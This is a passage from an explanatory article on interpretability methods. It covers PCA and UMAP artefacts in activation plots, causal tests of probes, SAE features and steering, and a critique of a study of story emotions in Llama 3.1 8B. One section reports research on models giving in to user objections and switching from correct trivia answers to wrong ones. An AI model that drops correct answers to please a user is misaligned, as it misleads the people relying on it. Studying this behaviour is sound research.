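so PCA finds z and also its slope z′, which rises and falls where the bump has only one peak. The same would happen to a thousand stories with one plot whose crisis comes a little earlier in some than in others. PCA would return several "arcs" for the one plot.

An arc on a PCA plot is not necessarily an artefact. Kolář lab's *Emotional Arcs and Random Diffusion* (2017) notes that data need not be random to produce cosines, even though random processes produce them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found an example in the training of an image classifier. Its millions of weights followed a path that closely resembled a random walk, apart from extra movement along the first component, although the network was learning to recognise images with 71% accuracy.

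### UMAP and its starting layout

UMAP is not a linear map, so the cosine formula does not apply to its final picture, but it may still apply to the initial layout. From that layout, UMAP moves the points, pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart. By default, the initial layout comes from *Laplacian eigenmaps*, a method that calculates coordinates from the graph of nearest neighbours. If each sentence's nearest neighbours are the sentences just before and after it, the graph is a chain, and the method's coordinates are also very close to cosines. In that case, UMAP starts from the arc that PCA would produce for a random walk.

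A UMAP plot can retain much of its initial layout. *ActUp* (2023) reports an experiment on 10,000 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, which UMAP is supposed to unroll. When the researchers replaced the default initial layout with a random one, UMAP failed to unroll the sheet. They concluded that the smooth result came largely from the initial layout, at least for these data. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (2019) used a simpler shape, a long flat strip. Its UMAP plots with random starts had visible artefacts at various settings for the number of neighbours and the spacing of points.

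Global positions are just as unreliable. *SQuadMDS* (2022) states that two runs from different random starts will very probably arrange the data differently on a large scale. *Statistical embedding* (2021) reports experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which UMAP with a random start preserved global structure as badly as t-SNE, an older method with a reputation for preserving it poorly. Given a good start, t-SNE did as well as UMAP. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that even the sizes and relative positions of clusters need not match the original space.

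### Long vectors and drifting tokens

One complication specific to language models is that the activation vector of a text's first token is very long. Ning and colleagues had to leave it out or shorten it. PCA squares distances, so one outlier can outweigh all the other vectors combined. Suppose 999 vectors have a total variance of 100, and one more lies at a distance of 1,000 from their average. It adds about 1,000²/1,000 = 1,000 to the variance, ten times as much as all the others together. The first component will then point toward that token, and the rest of the story will look like a single dot in the plot.

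When Ning and colleagues fed LLaMa single tokens from its vocabulary, the vast majority got very long vectors if they came first. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the special marker that started every text in LLaMa's training. The vectors become long after a few layers and shorten again near the end, so a plot from a middle layer is most at risk. The testimony study avoided this problem by averaging activations from position 50 onward, but a study that averages whole texts needs to rescale the vectors.

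Later tokens show such effects too. Ning and colleagues ran LLaMa on 64 passages from different books, each 2,048 tokens long, and averaged the activations at each position over all passages and over the middle layers. The averaging should have largely removed the story of any single book. A PCA projection of the averages still showed a clear shape, with a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud of later ones. The cause may be the way LLaMa encodes position, or attention outputs may become more alike as text accumulates, but the researchers could not tell which. Either way, the tokens of a short story may all fall in that tail and trace a smooth path whatever happens in the story.

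Plots that follow one token from layer to layer are even closer to the random-walk case than plots that follow a story from sentence to sentence. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the token's path is a sum of steps. In 2024, *Lines of Thought* described such paths as drift plus noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in PCA of a long random walk with drift, the first component picks out the drift and the others behave as they would in a walk without drift.

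*The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how people can misread the result. Its author had seen PCA plots of activations across layers that people interpreted as two behaviours, but the curves were the first two cosines. One rose steadily with depth, and the other peaked in the middle layers before returning to its starting level. In the author's simulations, a five-dimensional random walk still looked random on the plot, but a 500-dimensional one crossed it from left to right as though it were directed.

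### Controls

Several inexpensive checks can separate a story's shape from these effects. A researcher could apply them to the lantern story.

**Shuffled sentences.** She puts the sentences in random order, runs the model on the new text and plots the result on the same axes. If the path still dips in the middle, the dip reflects sentence number, not events. Shuffling the recorded vectors without rerunning the model is a much weaker control because, like word salad, it removes all resemblance between neighbours, so almost any orderly path will pass the test. A comment on *The purposeful drunkard* proposes a permutation test that would have the same weakness, because it breaks up the correlations in the data.

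**Matched random walks.** She generates artificial paths whose neighbouring points are as similar as those of the real path (the same *autocorrelation*), then runs PCA on each one separately. One easy way to make them is to add up the real steps between sentences in a different order. If the reordered paths bend just as neatly, she can't infer anything about the plot from the bend. The timing of the bend is more informative, because a random walk turns near its midpoint. She can write versions of the story in which Samuel falls down the hole in the third, sixth or ninth sentence and see whether the bend moves too.

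**Removal of sentence position.** With many stories, she can subtract the average activation for each sentence number:

h′ = h − (average of h over all stories at the same sentence number)

This removes any path that all the stories share. It also removes a real emotional arc if most of the stories darken in the middle, so a negative result is hard to interpret. Stories that each have their crisis at a different point would work better.

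The researcher repeats a UMAP plot with different settings and different seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and reports only the features that persist. Some of the repeats should start from random layouts, because runs that all start from the default layout may agree for that reason alone.

**Distances in the full space.** She measures how far apart the sentences are in all 4,096 dimensions. In a random walk with steps of length 1, the squared distance between two points is about the number of steps between them, so the first and last points are the furthest apart, even though they are at the same height on the parabola. If the rescue is closer to the opening than the fall is, the path has really turned back. But the test can miss a real return in mood, because the last sentence may also differ from the first in topic and characters. In that case, she should measure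 the distance along a mood direction found in other stories.

### When the objection does not apply

The cosine formula describes PCA fitted to a single path. When a researcher pools a few sentences from each of many stories and fits PCA to them all, no story has much influence on the axes. If the stories are independent random walks, their accidental directions average out, and the components point wherever activations vary most across the whole collection. The stories plotted on those axes then look like ordinary random walks, with ragged turns in different places. A comment on *The purposeful drunkard* makes the same point. Bigelow and colleagues pooled short stories in this way, so the parabola probably does not explain their arcs.

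PCA can adapt its axes to individual stories unless the number of stories is large compared with the number of directions in which activations vary strongly. With only ten stories in thousands of dimensions, it can adapt to each one. A researcher can avoid this problem by taking the axes from other data, for example by fitting a mood probe on one set of stories and using it to plot the paths of another.

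Pooling stories preserves whatever they have in common. If activations change with sentence number in the same way in every story, adding stories makes that change clearer, and Bigelow and colleagues did find sentence number in their PCA plot. A pooled study therefore still has to remove the effect of position, though it can skip the matched random walks.

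## Clear patterns that failed a causal test

A pattern can pass every check on the projection and still have no effect on the model's behavior. The clearest tests of this use logic puzzles, arithmetic and trivia, because researchers know the right answers and can count how often an intervention changes the model's answers.

### Readable steps in latent reasoning

Many language models solve problems better if they first write out intermediate steps. A *latent reasoning model* takes these steps without words. Before it answers, it feeds its own final activation back in as the next input several times. Each of these activations is a *latent thought*. Nobody can read a latent thought directly, so researchers decode it into words and look for signs of reasoning.

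Researchers had reported that in Coconut, a model that answers questions about chains of linked concepts, early thoughts decoded to several possible next links, and later thoughts concentrated on the links that lead to the answer. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all routes in parallel. In CODI, a model tested on school arithmetic, the thoughts decoded to intermediate results, which other researchers interpreted as a scratchpad.

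In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 small, along with controls. One control, "pause-as-thought", kept Coconut's training schedule but removed the feedback by replacing the thoughts with fixed learned tokens. It showed the same search pattern as Coconut. A version of Coconut with feedback but a disrupted schedule showed the reverse pattern, yet still answered 96.0% of the linked-concept questions correctly. On arithmetic, the pause-as-thought control's tokens decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. Neither pattern therefore depends on the mechanism that researchers thought produced it.

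The researchers then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Linked concepts | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disrupted schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut's search pattern appeared on the linked-concept questions, which it could answer without its thoughts. Removing the thoughts lowered its score by 28 points on arithmetic, where the search pattern was absent.

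Removing a model's thoughts can't show that the model doesn't use them, because it might use them when they are present and compute the answer another way when they are missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran each model on a question with a different answer and patched in activations from the original question. On linked concepts, patching the thoughts restored none of the original output, while patching the question tokens restored much of it. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together restored more than any other patch in both Coconut and CODI.

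In a last test, the researchers found the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, then deleted them or multiplied them by up to 100. On linked concepts, deleting them left accuracy unchanged, but multiplying them by large factors changed the answers of Coconut and the pause-as-thought control more often than doing the same to random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. But the result may show only that later layers respond to these directions when they are amplified far beyond their normal range. The main experiments used small models with only six latent thoughts, trained separately for each task.

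### SAE features that never switch on

A common way to work out what an SAE feature stands for is to compare its direction with a known direction by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked whether features that match a known direction also have the expected effects.

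Bal used a toy network whose true directions are known. It squeezes 32 input signals into 8 activations and rebuilds them, and in training it learned to represent 22 signals well and dropped the rest. Bal trained two SAEs with 128 features each on these activations. A good one could use 4 features at a time, and a deliberately poor one could use 13. For each of the 22 signals, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction, fed in examples that contained only that signal, set the SAE feature to zero and measured the network's output:

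ablation specificity = fall in the target signal's output / average absolute change in the other outputs

A value of 100 means the ablation affected its target 100 times as much as it affected the other signals on average. A value near 1 means the ablation did general damage. A value of zero can mean either that the ablation had no effect on the target or that the SAE feature was already at zero, so there was nothing to remove. Bal therefore also recorded how often each SAE feature was active when its signal was present.

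The good SAE had a median specificity of 168.8. The poor one had a median of 0, because 17 of its 22 matched features were never active for their signals. The paper's abstract presents these 17 as 77% of the features that pass the usual threshold, a cosine of at least 0.90, but only one of them passed it. When Bal retrained everything with reproducible settings, the poor SAE had matches above the threshold for 18 signals, and 3 of those were inert. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 were inert, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. So inert matches were a minority, but they occurred even when the geometric match was nearly perfect.

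The two perfect matches arose because the network had stored some pairs of signals as opposite ends of a single direction, and the good SAE had learned one feature for each pair. SAE features cannot be negative, so each feature was active for only one signal in its pair. If a language model stored joy and grief this way, an SAE feature for joy would also match the grief direction apart from its sign. That feature would be zero in every sad scene, so ablating it there would change nothing. Pushing activations the opposite way along the same direction could still produce grief. In the toy network, Bal found that forcing the two features negative raised the outputs of the "inert" signals, with steering specificities of 310 and 203.

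The network therefore uses those directions, but the SAE fails to capture them. If ablating an SAE feature changes nothing, the model may still use the corresponding direction.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. He estimated each concept's direction from a few prompts and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven matches passed, and one of them was never active. The median specificity was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so the ablations were hardly more precise than general damage. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Seven matches at one layer are too few to estimate how common inert features are in real models.

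### Why deleting one direction is not enough

A pattern can fail a causal test because the intervention is flawed. *Refit the Probe* showed, by refitting probes, that deleting a probe's direction can leave all the information in place. A flawed intervention can also make a pattern look causal when it isn't.

Jiang gave small four-layer models tasks that included tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones so far and composing a series of rearrangements of three objects. Deleting the probe's direction removed at most 4.9% of accuracy on these two tasks, which on its own would suggest that the models ignored it. Jiang then kept deleting directions until a new probe did no better than chance or 100 of the 128 were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, this removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting equally many random directions removed at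 most 3.9%.

Deleting a single direction reduced one model's accuracy by almost a third on a task that involves nested brackets, but a new probe still recovered the nesting depth perfectly. The drop therefore did not come from a loss of information that a linear probe can find.

The repeated deletions also gave one real negative result, in a training run of a model called Mamba. Removing 23 directions lowered the probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but the model still solved the odd-or-even task as well as before. The information may still have survived in a form that linear probes miss.

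Jiang describes two further ways a deletion test can mislead. A probe can find a direction along which activations hardly vary, so deleting it removes almost nothing. In a larger pretrained Mamba, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it lowered performance by 0.02%. Yet this is one of the two pretrained models whose accuracy collapsed when Jiang deleted many directions. The result also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, another pretrained model, the bracket probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. A researcher who ablates a story direction only at the layer where her probe is most accurate may therefore be testing the wrong layer.

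### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching has the opposite problem, because it can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023 combine a disconnected part with a dormant one. In their main example from a real model, GPT-2 has to supply the name "Mary" at the end of sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to Mary. They trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would push the model towards the other name, even though an earlier analysis had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

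MLP layers are prone to this because their hidden activations have many disconnected directions, which the layer's output matrix sends to zero. As a test, Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of their direction and patched again. They argue that if the effect then shrinks, the direction was misleading.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and applied this test to the toy model from the original paper. For an input x, it has three hidden activations and one output:

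h = (x, 0, x),  output = 2h₂ + h₃

Both sides agree that h₃ carries the signal. Patching h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raises the output only to 1.8, so the test rejects the correct direction.

That calculation depends on scaling. Patching formulas normally assume a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. But the test still cannot identify the toy model's misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, because it also gives 5 with rescaling and gives 2.6 without it, which is better than the correct direction does.

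Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. In the MLP layers, the patches produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas their own work on another model had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patches shifted the model's preference between the two names. That preference can shift a lot without changing the model's answer.

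The two groups disagree more deeply about what such a direction means. Wu and colleagues think it reflects how networks spread information over many neurons. Makelov and colleagues accept that it could combine two real signals that normally cancel out. But they expect to find such directions in nearly every MLP layer that lies between two components passing information to each other, and they think it unlikely that all those layers hold hidden signals. For comparison, they found a direction in the residual stream for the same task and checked it against what was already known about the components that write and read it.

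### Used features that look unused

A model can also depend on a component yet barely change when it is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads on ordinary text, although the compensation was incomplete and varied a lot. Bigelow and colleagues saw signs of this self-repair when they steered the emotions of stories.

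In the task with Mary and John, three attention heads copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's margin for the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. From this ablation alone, the three heads would seem to account for only about a tenth of the margin. The paper finds the backups by ablating each remaining component twice, once with the three heads in place and once without them, and looking for components whose effect is larger without them.

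A used component can look unnecessary even when nothing compensates for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one of several components changes the model's decision, while ablating any one of them does not. For example, suppose a model writes a cheerful sentence whenever h₁ + h₂ is above zero. A happy story gives (1, 1) and a bleak one gives (−2, −2):

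- ablating h₁ in the happy story: 0 + 1 = 1, still cheerful
- patching h₁ from the bleak story: −2 + 1 = −1, gloomy

The ablation alone would suggest that h₁ doesn't matter. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) generalizes the point by varying how strongly an intervention changes a direction and measuring the total effect at each strength. A single deletion tests only one strength, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on after damage from a component that always counteracts changes in proportion to their size.

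In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) chose steering over ablation to study how Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model from Google, represents its default assistant, role-played personas and the characters in stories it writes. They argue that ablation can miss a concept because an SAE may split it across several features, so removing one leaves the others. The model may also read the same information at several tokens and rebuild at one what the researcher removed at another. They report that in a preliminary check, ablating single features rarely changed behaviour they knew was tied to those features, but they give no figures.

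The researchers steered each feature up and down by twice its peak activation and had another language model describe the changes in 72 continuations. Steering in both directions can reveal effects that switching a feature off might miss. When they steered down certain features that make prose more literary, Gemma stopped writing as the character and began commenting on the task as an AI assistant.

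Strong steering makes false positives more likely. Danilov and colleagues tested features in six groups of 12 continuations, with each group combining a type of prompt with a steering direction. They kept a feature only if it had a consistent effect in at least 10 of the 12 continuations in at least two groups. When they put 50 random directions per layer through the same test, 72%, 60% and 40% passed at the three layers they studied.

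Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a feature is special, and the kind of effect it has is more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had effects that were faint or differed between groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected features. No random direction made a persona behave more like the default assistant. At the two deeper layers, however, only about 2% and 1% of the selected features did so, and there were only 30 and 20 random directions to compare, so a count of zero would be likely even if random directions had this effect as often as selected features.

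### A direction tested behind a gate

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how models sometimes give in and switch from a correct trivia answer to a wrong one when the user objects. They asked whether a direction in the residual stream corresponds to giving in, using 568 questions and eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. They set conditions for ablating a direction before they collected any data.

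For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, the researchers took the difference in mean activations between the two outcomes, then averaged these differences over questions to get a direction. Comparing outcomes within the same question keeps the direction from just separating hard questions from easy ones. A study of story mood could likewise compare sentences within a single story.

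A direction had to pass two tests on questions left out of the fitting. It needed an AUROC, the probability that it scores a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm, of at least 0.70 (chance is 0.5). It also had to beat a threshold that the researchers obtained by shuffling the outcomes within each question. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to detect whether the user had objected at all. The procedure scored 1.000 in all eight models, so failures on these tests were not due to a broken method.

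No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer passed, and all three larger ones did. The researchers ablated the direction in two of the models that passed and, as a negative control, in one that had failed:

| Model | AUROC | Gate | Change in reversed answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Pass | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Narrow pass | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
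| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Fail | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers that the model reversed fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, while it declined to commit to an answer about as often as before. Most of the behaviour remained, so Aamir and Bin Adil claim only that the direction plays some causal part. The rejected direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had exceeded its shuffled threshold of 0.580, so researchers relying on statistical significance alone would have accepted it.

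The negative control is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper says that ablating the rejected direction "moves nothing", but the interval for that effect includes −4.8, the full effect in the larger model. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, roughly one standard error. The rejected direction also came from a different model, so ablating it doesn't show what removing an arbitrary direction from Qwen2.5-7B would do. The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B is clearer, because its interval excludes −4.8.

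Matching within questions also doesn't control for the type of objection. The users' objections came in four types, such as plain doubt or an appeal to experts, and each type was used only once per question. Every comparison between giving in and holding firm on the same question therefore also compares two types of objection, so the direction could partly reflect their wording. When Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction for each type, all the directions within a model pointed at least slightly the same way, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation.

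The researchers think the margin by which a direction passes the gate may predict whether ablating it has an effect, but this is based on only three models. Qwen2.5-14B passed with 0.720 and would have been a fourth, but they postponed that ablation because of a spending limit. They predict it will have no effect.

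## Emotional trajectories of stories in Llama 3.1 8B

The graph of the lantern story comes from a larger set of experiments in *Stories in Space*. Bigelow and colleagues also trained probes on Llama's activations, steered the activations, and repeated the analysis with a control set of largely unrelated concepts. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, presents the results to general readers.

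The study starts from a theory about how language models adapt to the text they are given, which some researchers describe as Bayesian inference:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

Here x is the text so far and c is a concept, such as "this is a frightening story". A boy falling down a hole is more likely in a frightening story than in a cheerful one, so reading about his fall should raise the probability that the story is frightening and lower the probability that it is cheerful. Bigelow and colleagues add that the concepts lie in a low-dimensional space, with similar concepts close together, and that a story moves the model's "belief" along a path through it. Their experiments measure ratings and never calculate p(x | c), so they test the space and the path more than Bayes' rule. They leave open how the space relates to such probabilities.

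### Ratings and activations from the same stories

The researchers used the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions, and stored its weights with 4 bits each to save memory. The 2,500 training stories came from the SimpleStories collection, with 500 in each of five styles: adventure, classic, lighthearted, melancholy and tragic.

The researchers collected two kinds of data. For the ratings, they showed Llama the story up to the end of each sentence and asked for a whole number from 0 to 10 for each of six emotions (happiness, surprise, sadness, fear, disgust and anger). They also asked about six genres and six "Arbitrary" concepts, such as animals and magic. The arbitrary concepts served as a control because they were not expected to form a natural family. The lantern story has eleven sentences, so it yields 11 × 18 = 198 ratings.

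For the activations, they gave Llama the raw text with no question. Only this part of the data can support a latent narrative finding.

Each rating covers the whole story so far. So when the lantern story's path returns to the happy region at the end, Llama's rating has changed for the whole story, including the fall and the cries for help.

To draw the maps, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-rated sentences for each concept, with at most three from any story. They used UMAP to reduce the ratings to one low-dimensional map and the activations to another, and marked the average position of each concept's sentences. The researchers argue that if the two maps arrange the concepts in the same way, Llama's answers and internal states share a structure.

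### Three domains compared

The table gives the main results for each domain.

| Measure | Emotions | Genres | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe error at layer 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Correlation between distances in the two maps | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between steering side effects and closeness on the rating map | 0.65 | 0.42 | Map not predictive |

The probes predict Llama's ratings from activations computed without the question in its input. Their error is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and rating. Its size suggests the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, in which case an error of 0.09 is about nine tenths of a point on the original scale.

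Whether that is a small error depends on how much the ratings vary. The share of the variance that a probe explains is

1 − (error / standard deviation of the ratings)²

Bigelow and colleagues plot the distribution of the ratings but do not report the error of always guessing the average, so the probe errors are hard to interpret on their own. A probe with an error of 0.09 would explain 91% of the variance if the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 19% if the standard deviation were 0.1.

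The probes did almost as well on the control domain, the Arbitrary concepts, which were chosen for their lack of shared structure. Accurate decoding is therefore not evidence that a domain has a special geometry. It may show only that an activation retains enough information about the text for probes to decode many different properties, such as whether the story has animals in it. Searching the text for words from a simple list of animal names might detect that too.

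Goodfire also argues that Llama's ratings probably reflect what the model really believes about the story, because probes on the unprompted model's activations predict them so well. But the probes' accuracy isn't enough to support this conclusion, because a probe could predict the ratings from traces of the story's words even if Llama computed them only after reading the question.

### The comparison with human emotions

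Psychologists often describe emotions with the *valence-arousal model*. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how energetic it is. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger has high arousal and sadness has low arousal. In 1980, the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions around a circle on these two axes. Bigelow and colleagues compared their maps with emotion-word ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. Those ratings have a third dimension, dominance, which Bigelow and colleagues left out to get a two-dimensional space like Russell's circle.

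Distances between the six emotions in the human data correlated at 0.93 with distances on the map of Llama's ratings. Goodfire presents a similar comparison as evidence about Llama's activations, but the figure of 0.93 belongs to the map of its answers. The paper describes the match with the activation map as high too, without giving a number. If all three correlations use the same distances, the other two set a lower limit on the missing one:

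0.93 × 0.92 − √((1 − 0.93²)(1 − 0.92²)) ≈ 0.71

The activation map therefore probably resembles the human one. This is not surprising, since Llama learned from text by people who have emotions, as Goodfire points out. A model could learn from such text that "furious" is closer in meaning to "disgusted" than to "delighted" without tracking the mood of a story.

### How much can six points show?

The 15 distances between six concepts are not independent pieces of evidence. Six points on a flat map have 12 coordinates, but shifting or rotating the whole map changes no distance, so 9 numbers are enough to determine all 15 distances. If one concept is misplaced, five distances change at once.

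A suitable significance test keeps both maps fixed, shuffles the concept names on one, and counts how often the shuffled map matches the other as well as the real one does. Six names have only 6! = 720 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/720, or about 0.0014. Bigelow and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all three domains, which this test cannot produce.

The p-value for the Arbitrary domain is also too small for a calculation based on 15 distances. Even if the distances were independent, a correlation of 0.71 would give p ≈ 0.003, so the calculation must have used more than 15 values. It may have used every cell of a six-by-six table, which would count each distance twice and add six zeros for the distance from each concept to itself. Those zeros are the same in any two maps, so including them would also tend to inflate the correlations.

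The high correlation for emotions may largely reflect one division. The researchers' clustering puts happiness and surprise in one group and the four unpleasant emotions in the other, so 8 of the 15 distances cross between groups and 7 stay within them. Suppose that in both maps the distances within groups average 1 and those between groups average 3, and that around these averages they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected correlation is then about

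0.996 / (0.996 + 0.09) ≈ 0.92

where 0.996 is the variance due to the division and 0.09 the variance of everything else. Two maps that share nothing beyond "pleasant versus unpleasant" could thus match as closely as the real ones. There are 15 ways to pick two emotions out of six, so an arbitrary grouping into two and four would agree with another one time in 15.

Bigelow and colleagues do have evidence of a finer match. Their clustering method builds a tree by joining the closest concepts first and then joining the resulting groups. The rating map and the activation map produced identical trees for both emotions and genres. Even with the main division fixed, the four unpleasant emotions can form 15 different trees, so an exact match supports some shared structure within that group, though it involves only four items.

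The control domain is again the most useful comparison. Its correlation of 0.71 for unrelated concepts suggests that something in the method or the stories makes the maps agree somewhat regardless of the concepts. The difference between 0.92 and 0.71 is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09), even if we generously assume 15 independent distances. Bigelow and colleagues are not surprised to find some structure among the Arbitrary concepts. For example, animals in SimpleStories often talk, so animals and magic tend to occur together.

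The choice of sentences may also contribute. If a sentence could be among the top 1,000 for both sadness and fear, it would pull the average positions of both concepts towards the same place. When two lists share a fraction f of their sentences,

distance between the averages = (1 − f) × distance between the averages of the unshared sentences

The sentences that Llama rated highly for both sadness and fear would pull the two emotions closer together in both maps, as they would in any map that averages positions. A researcher could rule out this effect by allowing each sentence on only one list.

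Sentence position is another possible shared cause, since the activation map also reflects how far the story has progressed. If happy sentences tend to come late in these stories, a map that separates late sentences from early ones would partly separate happy sentences from fearful ones. Bigelow and colleagues do not report the map correlations after controlling for position.

### Steering the ratings

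The researchers tested whether Llama's answers depend on the activations by adding vectors to the activations and asking for the ratings again. They tried both probe weights and difference-in-means vectors.

Adding a probe's weights at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that the effect of steering towards happiness disappeared within a few layers. Adding the weights at several neighbouring layers did affect the output. The main text gives the number of layers as seven, but the appendix lists layers 7 to 14, which is eight. The difference-in-means vectors changed the ratings even when added at only one layer.

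Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair by later layers. Their measurements also allow another explanation. Suppose they add αv at an early layer and read the result at layer k with that layer's own probe, w_k. The reading changes by

α(w_k·v) + w_k·(change in what the layers in between add)

Under self-repair, the second term cancels the first. But the first term can also be zero on its own, if the later probe is orthogonal to v. The later probe would then not detect the vector even if all of it remained in the residual stream. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by measuring the later activations along v.

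The success of the other vectors makes it less likely that later layers restore a story's original mood after any disturbance, since they should then have undone a difference-in-means vector too. Perhaps the probe weights point in a direction that predicts the ratings well but is hardly used by later layers, like the unused activation in the toy model. Adding the vectors at seven or eight layers might then work because each one overlaps slightly with a direction the model does use. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

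Difference-in-means vectors had smaller side effects on other concepts than the probe weights, but also a smaller maximum effect on their target concept. In the probe experiments, the effect varied systematically with the strength of the intervention.

### Side effects that follow the map

When the researchers steered Llama towards sadness, its ratings of anger also rose and its ratings of happiness fell. The closeness of two concepts on the rating map correlated with the effect that steering for one had on the other, at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. A linear model fitted to some pairs of concepts could also predict the effects for other pairs.

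This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the researchers built the map from ratings of unaltered stories, before any intervention, so its predictions could have failed. Damage to the model from the added vectors would not explain why anger rose and happiness fell, and a general tendency to answer with higher numbers would have raised both. In the Arbitrary domain, the predictions did fail. Steering had weaker effects on the target and stronger ones on other concepts, and the map did not predict which concepts would change. This result therefore separates the control domain clearly from the other two, which the map correlations did not do.

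A further analysis used the two top-level groups in each domain. Effects on concepts in the same group as the target remained, but the average effect on concepts in the other group disappeared for emotions and genres.

The correlations may be too high. Steering for each of six concepts and asking about the other five gives 30 side effects. With 30 values, a correlation of 0.42 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. The paper reports 0.01, which fits 36 values, so the calculation may have included the six cases where the concept steered for was also the one asked about. Those cases are not side effects, and because they have a distance of zero and should show the largest effects, they would produce a correlation even if the true side effects were random. For example, if the effect on the target is two standard deviations above the average side effect, and the average distance between concepts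 is twice the standard deviation of those distances, the six extra cases alone would yield a correlation of 0.40.

A one-sided test on 30 values would also give 0.01, so this remains a suspicion. The failure in the Arbitrary domain is some evidence against an artefact, because the same six cases should have created a correlation there too. But effects on the target were weaker in that domain, so the artefact would also have been weaker.

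There is also the question of what the added vectors contain. Suppose that Llama stores sadness and anger along two separate directions at right angles, a_s and a_g, and that sad stories are often angry as well. Let the sad passages average 0.8 for sadness and 0.5 for anger, and the others 0.2 and 0.1. The difference in means is then

v = (0.8 − 0.2)a_s + (0.5 − 0.1)a_g = 0.6a_s + 0.4a_g

Adding this "sadness" vector also adds anger, at two thirds of the strength. Sadness and anger ratings rise together across the stories, which is why the vector includes anger and why the rating map would place the two emotions close together. The vector's side effects would therefore match the map, even though the model kept the two emotions entirely separate and had no other emotional geometry.

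This cannot be the whole explanation. In the simple model above, a probe with enough data would recover a_s alone and cause no side effects, but in the experiment the probe weights had larger side effects than the difference-in-means vectors. To isolate Llama's contribution, the researchers could choose sad and non-sad passages with the same average anger. If steering with the resulting vector still raised anger, the link would have to come from Llama, not the choice of passages.

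Steering with random vectors would help here too, because some of them will raise the sadness rating by chance. If the anger rating also rises each time, the two ratings are linked somewhere after the steered layer, perhaps only when Llama produces its answer.

### What remains untested

In every steering experiment, the researchers measured the same kind of rating they had used to train the probes. The experiments show that Llama's answers to "how sad is this story?" depend on activations that an added vector can shift. But models are rarely asked that question. The study did not have Llama continue its stories after steering, so it doesn't show whether the same activations affect the next sentence of the lantern story.

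Goodfire suggests that they might, because models learn by predicting the next word, which sometimes depends on the course of the whole story. The post's example is the line "No, I am your ___" from *The Empire Strikes Back*. One could test the idea by ablating an emotional direction and checking whether the right words become less likely at such moments. New stories whose last word depends on their mood would make a better test than this famous line, which a model may have memorized.

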